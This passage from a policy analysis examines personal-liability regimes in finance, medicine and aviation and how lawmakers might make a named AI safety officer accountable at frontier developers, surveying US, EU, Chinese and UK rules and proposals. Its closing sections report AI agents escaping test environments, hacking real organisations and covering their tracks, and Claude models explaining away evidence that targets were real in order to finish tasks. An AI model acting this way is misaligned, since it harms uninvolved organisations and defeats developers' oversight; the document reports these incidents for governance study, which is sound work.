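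Evidence about the accounts themselves is more useful. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) covers two ways to make profits look better. A company can choose flattering estimates, for example of how many customers will fail to pay, or it can change the business itself, for example by cutting research to meet a quarterly target. After 2002, flattering estimates became less common and changes to the business more common. Such changes can do more damage to the company, but an executive who makes them can still truthfully certify the figures. Similarly, if an AI safety officer certified the results of particular tests, the danger might move to something the tests did not cover.

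None of this evidence isolates the effect of certification, because Congress also strengthened audit committees, required reports on internal controls and created a regulator for auditors. Executives had also just watched Enron collapse and may have become more careful without any new law.

Auditors resemble Qualified Persons (QPs) more than chief executives do, because they check other people's work. Since about 2009, the partner in charge of a British company audit has had to sign the report in his or her own name as well as the firm's. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found that companies' accounts then showed fewer signs of manipulation, auditors were more willing to state reservations about the accounts in their reports, and audits became more expensive. The change came during a financial crisis, which Carcello and Li tried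 to allow for by comparing British companies with foreign ones.

The British law expressly rules out any additional civil liability for the partner as a result of signing. If the signature did improve audits, the most likely reasons are reputation and a stronger sense of responsibility, which lawmakers could create more easily than the threat of a fine. But the effect may not be reliable, since Cunningham and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, found little evidence that audits improved when the United States began requiring audit firms to disclose the partner's name.

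### What British firms told the regulators

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) is the fullest official study of a regime that holds named people accountable. In early 2020 the PRA surveyed 140 banks and insurers, and 120 responded. At each firm, one part of the survey went to a senior manager and the other to the people who run the regime there.

| Subject | Response |
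| --- | --- |
| Behaviour in the industry | 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms saw a meaningful change for the better |
| Working practices of the senior manager and immediate colleagues | 83% of senior managers saw a positive change, and 14% saw none |
| Handovers between senior staff | 94% of firms reported an improvement |
| Whistleblowing procedures | 47% of firms reported an improvement |
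| Holding individuals to account | 94% of firms found that the regime helped at least occasionally |
| Risk aversion in the industry | Half of firms saw an increase |
| Filling senior posts | 83% of firms had no difficulty that they attributed to the regime |

The main problem with the survey is that the firms were answering their own regulator, which approves their managers and can investigate them. The PRA itself advised some caution for this reason. The respondents had also spent years putting the regime into practice, which may have made them reluctant to say it achieved nothing. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the sample of 120 was less than a tenth of about 1,500 firms, but this is less serious because a sample of that size can be large enough if it is representative.

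Self-reports are most believable when they concern things the respondent has seen. A manager probably knows whether her predecessor left better handover notes, but she can only guess whether bankers across the industry behave better, and she cannot know whether a bank would have failed without the regime. Reports of increased risk aversion are also ambiguous, because a bank could be refusing either reckless loans or sound ones.

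The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, avoided some of these problems in a separate survey by asking employees about their bosses. In 2016, the year the regime began, 58% agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially if things went wrong, and by 2019 this had risen to 66%. The rise is encouraging, but the group of employees surveyed had changed, and there was no comparison group outside the regime.

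The PRA's own records are weaker evidence of an effect than the survey. In about four and a half years, with roughly 7,850 senior posts covered, firms reported disciplining senior managers for breaking conduct rules only 16 times. Firms also reported nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut a responsible person's variable pay, but the PRA could not confirm that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent.

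HM Treasury received 83 responses to its 2023 call for evidence, from firms, trade bodies, academics and others. Over two thirds said that the regime had achieved its aims. Several worried that so few enforcement actions might lead managers to think that breaches had no consequences. Some credited the regime with helping the authorities to handle the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, which may be true but cannot be tested from the responses. People chose whether to reply, so the responses do not represent the industry as a whole.

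By April 2026 HM Treasury had concluded that several of the statutory requirements did not further improve governance or conduct. Some respondents to its later consultation called the certificate for less senior staff a formality that added little to what firms already recorded, but most still wanted to keep individual accountability for senior managers.

No published academic study appears to isolate the regime's effect on how much risk British banks take. Such a study would be difficult to design because the regime covered every bank on the same day, while regulators were also tightening the rules on capital and bonuses. The regime was extended to insurers and smaller financial firms at different times, which makes its effect on them easier to study, though those firms cause different kinds of harm.

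### Fewer reports after a prosecution

In December 1998 an airliner taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility had to brake hard because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Nobody was hurt, but Dutch prosecutors charged the air traffic controllers. Courts eventually found them guilty without imposing a penalty. Safety researcher Sidney Dekker writes in *Just Culture* (2007) that incident reports from controllers fell by half after the case.

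By contrast, Denmark passed a law in 2001 that protected pilots and controllers from punishment for most incidents they reported, and made reporting compulsory. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, the Danish air traffic control company received 980 reports in the following year, compared with 15 the year before. Part of the increase must be due to the new obligation, and the low starting number left a lot of room for improvement.

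Both accounts describe a single organisation without a comparison group, and neither can show whether the reporting made flying safer. But the changes were large and quick, and staff had an obvious reason to behave this way. This is probably the best evidence that personal punishment can do harm.

It applies directly to punishing front-line staff. A penalty for the accountable manager might do less to deter an engineer from reporting a worn pump, or might deter them about as much if the manager lets staff know that bad news in writing is unwelcome. At a frontier developer, the people who find dangerous behaviour in a model are often researchers several levels below any likely AI safety officer. If their notes could later help convict their boss, some may raise problems only in conversation, leaving no written record for the officer to rely on or a regulator to read.

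### Defensive paperwork

A month after the Korean Act took effect, Asia Economy's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* described safety staff as busy protecting executives from liability. Inspections by several authorities, clients and their own headquarters added to their workload. A survey a year later was more positive. Choi's *One Year Since Implementation* reports that the share of companies able to respond to the law rose from 31% to 61%. That figure does not measure factory safety, however, and four in ten companies still did not understand the law.

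British firms have described a milder version of the same problem. In the PRA's survey, some said that risk aversion had increased partly because they were unsure how much they had to document. Respondents to the 2023 call for evidence said that unclear guidance led firms to do more than the rules required. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the paperwork is useful. A written record of who approved a decision can seem defensive to the person writing it and still be what an investigator needs.

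Defensive behaviour is better documented in medicine, where patients can sue individual doctors. *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (Studdert and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 824 doctors in Pennsylvania. 93% said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering unnecessary tests, and 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by avoiding risky procedures. These are self-reports too, and doctors who wanted changes to malpractice law had a reason to exaggerate. Most of the doctors were insured, so a ban on insurance or indemnities might make defensive behaviour worse.

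Psychological experiments suggest that the effects of accountability depend on its form. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed a large number of them. People thought harder and more self-critically when they knew in advance that they would have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. The audience also had to care more about how they reached a decision than about the outcome. People who learned they were accountable only after committing themselves tended to defend what they had already done. These findings favour naming an officer before testing begins and judging the officer on the quality of the assessment more than on the outcome. They also suggest that if the chief executive makes his or her own preference obvious, the officer may look for reasons to agree.

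A study by Kyunghyun Kim and Sungmin Seo, reported by Asia Economy, found that the Korean Act could also discourage long-term investment in environmental, social and governance projects by raising companies' short-term costs and uncertainty.

### Recruitment and departures

Most British firms say they can still fill their senior posts. In the PRA's survey, 17% reported difficulties. A few of these had trouble finding heads of operations and chief risk officers, whose responsibilities are especially broad, and a few thought people had become less willing to be non-executive directors. Others blamed a general shortage of skills. In the 2025 consultation, several firms told HM Treasury that individual accountability deterred foreign candidates, particularly Americans. But they also complained about slow approvals and the British rules on deferred pay, so it is hard to say how many candidates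 accountability alone put off.

The evidence from American boards is somewhat better. Linck, Netter and Yang (2009), in *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on the Supply and Demand for Directors*, found that insurance premiums for directors and officers more than doubled after the Act and that directors' pay rose considerably, especially at small companies, relative to their size. Boards still filled their seats, but with more lawyers, financial experts and retired executives, and fewer people who were currently running a company. An AI company might similarly find a safety officer easily enough but appoint a cautious lawyer when it needed someone who could understand a model's test results.

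Proofpoint, which sells security products, surveyed 1,600 chief information security officers in 16 countries for its *Voice of the CISO* (2024). Of these, 66% worried about personal liability, and 72% said they would not join an organisation that did not insure its directors and officers. Proofpoint has an interest in worried customers, and people often accept jobs they said they would refuse. Still, an AI law that banned insurance for legal costs as well as for fines would probably deter some good candidates.

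No reliable count exists of compliance or security officers who resigned or turned down a post because of personal liability. Even a good count would be hard to interpret, because a new duty is working when it leads careless officers to leave, but it harms the public when careful officers leave because the chief executive can overrule them and they would take the blame.

### The Qualified Person and the accountable manager

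No published study appears to isolate the effect of either role, even though the QP has existed for half a century. Every licensed medicine maker in the EU must have a QP, and every airline must have an accountable manager, so researchers have no similar companies without one to compare them with. Lawmakers also introduced each role as part of a larger set of rules, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of the other rules.

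Comparing countries does not solve the problem. American medicine makers must have a quality control unit with authority to reject a batch, but federal manufacturing rules give that authority to a department and do not require a personally licensed expert to certify each batch. Researchers could compare recalls in the United States and Europe, but the results would be hard to interpret because the regulators inspect factories differently and define recalls differently, and a strict QP might uncover more defects. Many of the same factories also supply both markets.

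Aviation has better accident data, but fatal accidents were becoming rarer long before safety management systems spread, thanks to more reliable engines, collision warnings, better training and many other changes. An airline can also have a negligent accountable manager for years without a crash. The case for both roles therefore depends on the reasoning behind their design and on long practical experience. That experience is some evidence that the roles are useful, since regulators and companies have had decades to notice if they weren't, but it doesn't show how many bad batches or accidents the named person prevented.

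### Which outcomes researchers have measured

Researchers have measured four kinds of outcome, with very different degrees of confidence.

| Outcome | Best available measurement | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-taking | Borrowing, bad loans and losses at New England banks | Whether modern regulatory duties have the same effect |
| Accidents | Injuries and deaths at Korean companies before and after the Act | More than two years of data, and effects on rare disasters |
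| Paperwork | Firms' accounts of documentation and compliance costs | How much of the work improves a decision |
| Staffing | Directors' pay and backgrounds, and surveys of firms | Who refused a post or resigned, and why |

The table does not include the outcomes that matter most for a safety officer with a veto. Nobody has counted how often named persons refuse to sign, how often the company then bypasses them, or how many refusals turn out to be right. There is also no comparison of officers who have a veto with officers who can only object. In the earlier model of refusal, this difference could decide whether a penalty has any effect, but the model's numbers were invented, and there are no real ones to replace them.

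Disasters are too rare to show whether personal accountability improves safety. South Korea has hundreds of workplace deaths a year, yet researchers could not detect a clear effect of its accountability law on them after two years. AI has only a handful of frontier developers and may have no catastrophes, so a regulator could wait decades without learning anything from accident figures. It would learn sooner from refusals, overrides, delayed releases and staff reports, if companies had to record them from the start.

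## Named persons in AI law and in current proposals

No law in force appears to make a named person at a frontier developer personally liable for the safety of its models. New York and California place duties and penalties on the company. An EU code of practice gives particular executives responsibility for dangerous models, but the European Commission can fine only the company. China fines individual managers, mainly over data and network security.

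### The clause New York removed

New York nearly required AI developers to name a responsible person. The governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer had to adopt a written safety protocol before deploying a frontier model, and the protocol had to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance".

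The developer could choose the designated managers, and the Act gave them no powers or protection from dismissal and set no personal penalty for them. The developer would have paid any fines, which could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But the Act banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. A designated manager could have cited that ban when arguing against a release.

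Neither provision is in the final version. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026 after negotiating changes with legislators, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original text and replaces it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the new text, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers, among other things, its "internal governance practices". The developer can assign compliance to a senior executive, a committee, or no specific person or group. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million.

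The new text requires the developer to give the state the names of a contact person and two substitutes. Their job is to receive inquiries from officials, which a junior lawyer could do.

An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can add reporting requirements. The department already requires banks and insurers to file a yearly cybersecurity statement signed by their highest-ranking executive and their chief information security officer. The office might ask AI developers for a similar signature, but the Act provides no penalty for the person who signs.

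### California's protection for safety staff

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. California and New York require identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In California, the company pays the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that the aim is to learn enough about the risks to write better policies later. Legislators with that aim have less reason to decide now which executive should answer for a failure.

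The law specifically protects safety staff, defined as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a superior. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

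An AI safety officer who told the chief executive why a release was dangerous would probably qualify for protection in California. The state therefore makes objecting less risky without adding a personal penalty, much as the GDPR does for data protection officers. New York offers no such protection. Legislators removed it from an earlier version of the RAISE Act, according to DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025).

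Both states also penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. If the framework required a safety officer's approval before release, releasing a model without it would therefore break the law. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, has provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer. But a company can rewrite its framework. New York gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so a chief executive could apparently drop the approval requirement, release the model and tell the public about the change weeks later.

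### Executive roles in the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code's safety chapter is more specific about people than either American law.

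| Responsibility for systemic risk | Who would normally hold it |
| --- | --- |
| Overseeing how the company manages the risk | A committee of the board |
| Managing the risk and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who may not also run research or products |
| Giving assurance that the process is adequate | The head of internal audit or an outside body |

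The executive who supports and monitors the work closely resembles an AI safety officer. Under the code, the company should also give everyone with one of these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The executives who develop the models keep responsibility for the risk, so they cannot easily pass it to the safety specialist. Aviation similarly divides responsibility between the accountable manager and the safety manager.

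However, the code gives the monitoring executive neither a veto nor a personal duty. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Act provides no matching fine for the developer's executives. If an executive denied the safety team the computing power it needed, the company might have to explain this to the Commission, but the executive would face consequences only from the company.

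The AI Act requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there, who can be an individual or a company, to keep documents and deal with the regulator. A representative who has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act must end the arrangement and tell the regulator why. UK law has a similar rule for departing auditors. The representative's report could alert the Commission to a problem, though the representative may know only what the developer chooses to send.

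### Fines on managers in China

Chinese law holds individuals liable more often. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to appoint someone responsible for network security. If a company breaks its security duties, officials can fine both the company and the managers directly responsible. Since amendments took effect in January 2026, individuals can be fined up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) in the most serious cases, such as when critical infrastructure loses its main functions. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 sets the same maximum and also lets officials bar the person from senior posts for a time.

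China's 2023 rules on generative AI rely largely on these older laws for their penalties. Companies that register an algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, also have to name an algorithm security officer. Under the older laws, officials could fine a manager personally if a developer's model leaked personal data or spread banned content. It is less clear whether they could fine a manager for a model that was itself dangerous, for example one that helped someone design a weapon.

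The best-known fines on individuals come from outside AI. In July 2022 China's Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan over its handling of data, and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. Regulators elsewhere have often penalized only less senior executives, such as Thomas Haider at MoneyGram and Carlos Abarca at TSB. But Didi's fine was about 8,000 times as large as either executive's, and a rich founder would hardly notice 1 million yuan. An officer at an AI company also cannot be sure in advance whom officials will consider directly responsible.

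### Answering the regulator under the Online Safety Act

The nearest technology statute is the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which covers social media, search engines and some AI services. The regulator, Ofcom, can formally demand information from a company and require it to name a senior manager who is able to make sure it complies. If the company then commits an offence, such as ignoring the demand, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it is also guilty. The more serious offences, such as knowingly giving Ofcom false information, carry up to two years in prison. Managers have a defence if they did not know that the company had named them.

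This offence is fair, probably because the manager whom the company names answers only for its reply to one request, not for whether the service is safe. The manager can find the documents, question the staff who wrote them and correct the reply without a budget for new safeguards or agreement from the sales department. The cases of Jes Staley and Joe Sullivan also suggest that individual blame is easiest to establish when someone hides facts from a regulator. At an AI company, the equivalent would be one executive who answered for the accuracy of the test results the company sent to the government.

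The Act treats children's safety differently. A company commits a crime if it fails, without a reasonable excuse, to take particular steps that Ofcom has ordered to protect children. Any officer who consented to the failure, connived at it or caused it by neglect also commits a crime. The officer need not have been named beforehand, but Ofcom must already have told the company exactly what to do. No senior manager appears to have been prosecuted under either provision so far.

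### AI without its own senior manager in UK finance

UK financial regulators considered a dedicated AI role and decided against it. In 2022 the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA asked whether they should add AI to the prescribed responsibilities that a firm must assign to a senior manager. Most respondents opposed the idea. Banks use AI in lending, fraud detection, trading and customer service, and one executive could hardly control all of it. The managers of those areas were also already accountable for their systems.

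Noon (2026) explains in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* that the manager responsible for retail lending is also accountable for the AI used in lending decisions. That manager must be able to show that they took reasonable steps to oversee the system, even if nobody mentioned AI when offering them the job. This keeps accountability with someone who can switch the system off. But the head of lending may understand the model poorly, and when several departments share a model, it may be unclear which manager is accountable for a fault. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers over harm caused by AI.

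The argument against a separate role is weaker at a frontier developer, because one person could reasonably examine each of its few large decisions about which models to release, whereas a bank makes thousands of small decisions about where to use AI. The argument still partly applies to a developer's internal use of its models, which may spread through every team.

Noon also warns that investigators tend to trace who raised a risk, who oversaw the function and who signed off. He thinks this leads them to compliance and risk staff in most organisations, whether or not anyone had formally given those staff the responsibility, though he offers no figures. An AI safety officer without any legal duty could be blamed in the same way.

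### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

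The accord had no dates until the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

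All of these are commitments by companies. The leader of each internal team may come to resemble an AI safety officer, but the accord gives that person no veto or personal duty. The chief executives, like an airline's accountable manager, signed a promise about safety. A regulator can restrict the airline if its manager does not keep the promise, but a chief executive who missed the January deadline would face only embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the White House.

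A company that lied about its progress could face more serious consequences. From January 2027, New York will prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Here too, the penalty would fall on the company.

### Who would answer under the proposals

Several people want to go further. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the AI-risk campaign group Future of Life Institute, would make executives and directors personally liable for the worst conduct. The investor Giorgos Tsetis also wants executives held accountable (Tsetis, 2026, *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have a bill on hacking by AI agents. Three members of the House have published an outline of a SAFE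 AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's model bill for state legislators, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), focuses on the company.

| Proposal | Who would answer | What would make them liable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aguirre | The company, and in some cases executives and directors | Harm alone for the company, and gross negligence or wilful misconduct for individuals |
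| Tsetis | Executives | Releasing a model despite known serious risks, neglecting safety teams or hiding problems |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Operators and developers of AI agents, and also executives according to Murphy | For developers, a lack of reasonable safeguards when they knew or should have known that the agent could hack |
| SAFE AI Act outline | The company | Breaking new federal safety rules |
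| ARCH Act | The company, and possibly the people who run it | Catastrophic harm alone |

None of the five appears to require a company to appoint a safety officer.

### The case for executive liability

In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposed that a company be strictly liable for harm from a system that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy. More limited systems could qualify for ordinary fault-based rules. Executives and board members would be personally liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the most serious cases.

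This is close to the combination that Polinsky and Shavell recommend. It would spare an executive or a safety officer who made an honest mistake. But gross negligence usually means conduct far below what anyone could reasonably expect, and that is hard to prove when there is no settled standard for releasing a model. The UK offence of causing a bank to fail has a similar threshold and has apparently led to no prosecutions.

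Tsetis argues from his experience as a co-founder of Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements. He writes that he would have been legally responsible if the supplements had caused harm, and that this worry kept him awake. He considers the worry a good thing because it made him look for dangers that were missing from the safety checklist. AI leaders, by contrast, may in his view gain billions from a decision and risk nothing personally if it endangers the public. He answers the objection that liability would stifle innovation by saying that his own liability helped him win the trust on which his company grew.

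He now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. This makes his argument somewhat more credible, since he could lose money if liability slowed them down. But the liability would fall on executives rather than on investors like him, and he might gain if customers came to trust AI more. One successful career is also weak evidence. The study of New England bankers supports his argument better, because it compared people who had more to lose with people who had less.

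Tsetis wants executives to face consequences when they release a system they know poses serious risks, underfund safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish them for every failure, and he leaves open whether the law should be civil or criminal. Nearly everything on his list would be done by someone above a safety officer. Under such a rule, the officer's written warning would become evidence against an executive who ignored it, which would give the officer some influence even without a veto.

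An executive could avoid liability by making sure that no warning ever arrived in writing. Tsetis expects instead that leaders who face liability will want to hear about problems early. That seems more likely if the law also punishes failing to find out about them, as the UK duty of responsibility does.

Any new liability also faces political resistance. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on the subject on 30 September, most Republican members stressed the need to keep ahead of China, Roll Call reported. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, was an exception.

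### When an AI agent breaks into a computer

The Hawley-Murphy bill responds to incidents in 2026 in which AI agents hacked real organisations. In one, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment, tried to steal data from the AI company Hugging Face and covered their tracks, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, does not clearly cover hacking by AI agents. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at the companies had told the agents to hack anyone. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), a CyberScoop article, quotes Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official who would not bring charges under the present law. Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, thinks that only the first company could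 plead ignorance, because after several incidents everyone knows what agents can do. The law professor Paul Ohm told the senators that the reports on OpenAI would read like a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He suggested using consumer protection and injury law, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

The bill would amend the hacking law to cover both operators and developers of agents. As 葉 describes it, an operator would be criminally and civilly liable for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could do it. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is unusually low for a serious crime.

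It is less clear which individuals would be at risk. The bill makes operators and developers liable, as *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) also reports. But Murphy promised in a press release, carried by Targeted News Service, to make developers "Prioritize Safety or Face Prison Time", and he has said that executives could go to jail. A company cannot be jailed, so prosecutors would need to charge a person who took part in the crime.

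At a developer, different people may meet the two elements of the offence. The safety team tests whether an agent can hack, so the team's head is the person who most clearly knew it could. The executives decide how much to spend on safeguards and when to launch. If prosecutors treated knowledge as the main sign of guilt, a careful safety officer would be easier to convict than a chief executive who had never read the test results. A court could avoid this by asking, as in *Park*, who had the power to add the safeguards.

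### Putting liability on the company

The SAFE AI Act outline appeared on 19 November. The announcement by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes compulsory safety frameworks and incident reports, civil penalties, and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Representative Celeste Maloy, one of the three members behind it, says that the bill would have outsiders check the companies' work. The announcement mentions no personal penalties. But states could adopt stronger protections, so New York could restore its clause on senior personnel or go further.

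Another House proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, is also aimed at the company. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

The ARCH Act is the strictest of these proposals. It treats developing and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category for work that stays risky however careful people are. A developer would have to pay for a catastrophe even if it had made no mistake, and could not argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If several developers contributed to the model, each would be liable for the whole amount and could then seek a share from the others.

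A company facing such a bill would have good reason to give its safety officer real power, at least if it had enough money to pay for the harm.

The bill's definition of a developer may also include individuals. It covers anyone who controls such a company "through day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. It excludes passive investors, and individual board members who do not exercise that authority. This suggests that a chief executive who does exercise it could be personally liable without fault. The Future of Life Institute may have had parent companies and subsidiaries in mind, but the bill does not define a "person" as a company.

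This definition probably excludes an AI safety officer with no say over releases, but it might include one who can veto them, because a veto resembles managerial authority over releases. That officer would then be liable for a catastrophe however careful the assessment had been, and could avoid the risk only by refusing every release or turning down the job. Legislators could prevent this by limiting the bill to companies or by requiring fault before any individual is liable.

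## Three ways to give an AI safety officer a personal duty

Lawmakers could adapt the regimes in medicine, aviation and finance to frontier developers. In the certifier design, an AI safety officer must sign before each release, as a Qualified Person (QP) signs for each batch of medicine. In the chief executive design, the head of the company is personally accountable for safety and must give the safety officer direct access and enough money. In the map design, the chief executive, the safety officer and the head of research each have their own written duty.

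| Part | Certifier | Chief executive | Map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | The officer certifies that each release meets set requirements | The chief executive ensures that safety work has enough money, staff and time, and the officer reports honestly and promptly | The chief executive answers for releases and resources, the officer for assessments, and the head of research for training, internal use and containment |
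| Power | A veto over release | The chief executive controls budgets and launch dates, and the officer has direct access to the chief executive and the board | Each person controls their own area, and the officer can halt a dangerous test |
| Test of fault | Signing without the care that a competent certifier would take | Failing to take reasonable steps, including steps to find out about problems | Failing to take reasonable steps in one's own area |
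| Sanction | Suspension or a ban from certifying, with a fine for serious carelessness | For the chief executive, a fine based on pay or a ban from running a frontier developer. For the officer, a penalty only for misleading or late reports | A fine or ban for whoever failed |
| Protection | The company needs the regulator's consent to dismiss the officer | The chief executive must answer the officer's warnings in writing by a deadline | A recorded objection counts in the officer's favour, and a named director answers for the officer's independence |

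All three would forbid the company from paying an individual's fine and would reserve prison for people who lie to the regulator or hide a danger from it.

### A signature before each release

The certifier design depends heavily on what counts as a release. A law that covered only public launches would leave out internal use and limited previews. A wider law would also require a signature before staff first use a model in their own work, before an outside tester receives it without its usual safeguards, and before each major update. This would close most ways around the veto, but it could require dozens of signatures a year, and an officer who signs that often may stop reading closely.

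The officer would need the right to see every test result, order further tests and question the people who ran them, but would not need to control how the company trains its models. If the officer refused to sign, a second qualified person could sign only after answering the officer's reasons in writing, with a copy to the regulator.

### A chief executive who must pay and listen

An AI law modelled on aviation's accountable manager would need to add a personal penalty, because the EU aviation rules set none.

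At a frontier developer, the resources a safety officer needs include computing power and time. Safety tests compete with research for the same chips, and a three-week test is of little use if the launch is days away. Lawmakers could not sensibly fix a safety budget in advance, but they could require the chief executive to record each of the officer's requests that is refused, with reasons. The officer should also be a full member of the committee that decides on releases, which is more than aviation guidance gives an airline's safety manager.

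### Three written duties

The map design includes the head of research because many dangers arise before the safety officer has anything to assess. The head of research decides how to train the model and which teams may use it early.

The difficult part is recording who makes decisions where two areas meet. If a contractor tests a model, for example, the map has to show whether the safety officer or the head of research must check the contractor's computers. Anything missing from the statements should fall to the chief executive, who would then have a personal reason to look for gaps. Because the company drafts the statements, the regulator should reject any that assign a task to someone without the authority or budget for it.

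### The tests that reached real companies

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that four of its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Irregular, which specialises in such tests, had built these as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the first three. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which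 programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped after concluding that the target was real. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

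In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (a tendency of the models to act against their developers' intentions). On 9 September, it concluded that the models had also shown two forms of misalignment: they explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. When researchers replayed parts of that model's incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, it still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

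None of the three designs was law in 2026, so any conclusion about who would have been liable under them is hypothetical.

### Who would have signed

Anthropic runs these tests before release, partly to decide which safeguards a model needs. A certifier law that covered only public releases would therefore not have required anyone to sign before the tests. The officer would have signed later, on whether Mythos 5 was fit to release.

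The officer would have had reassuring but incomplete evidence on that question. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained with early forms of exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, for instance by rewarding it for giving up when a task is impossible. Anthropic left these out of the other version's training because it was unsure of their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake and thinks their removal probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

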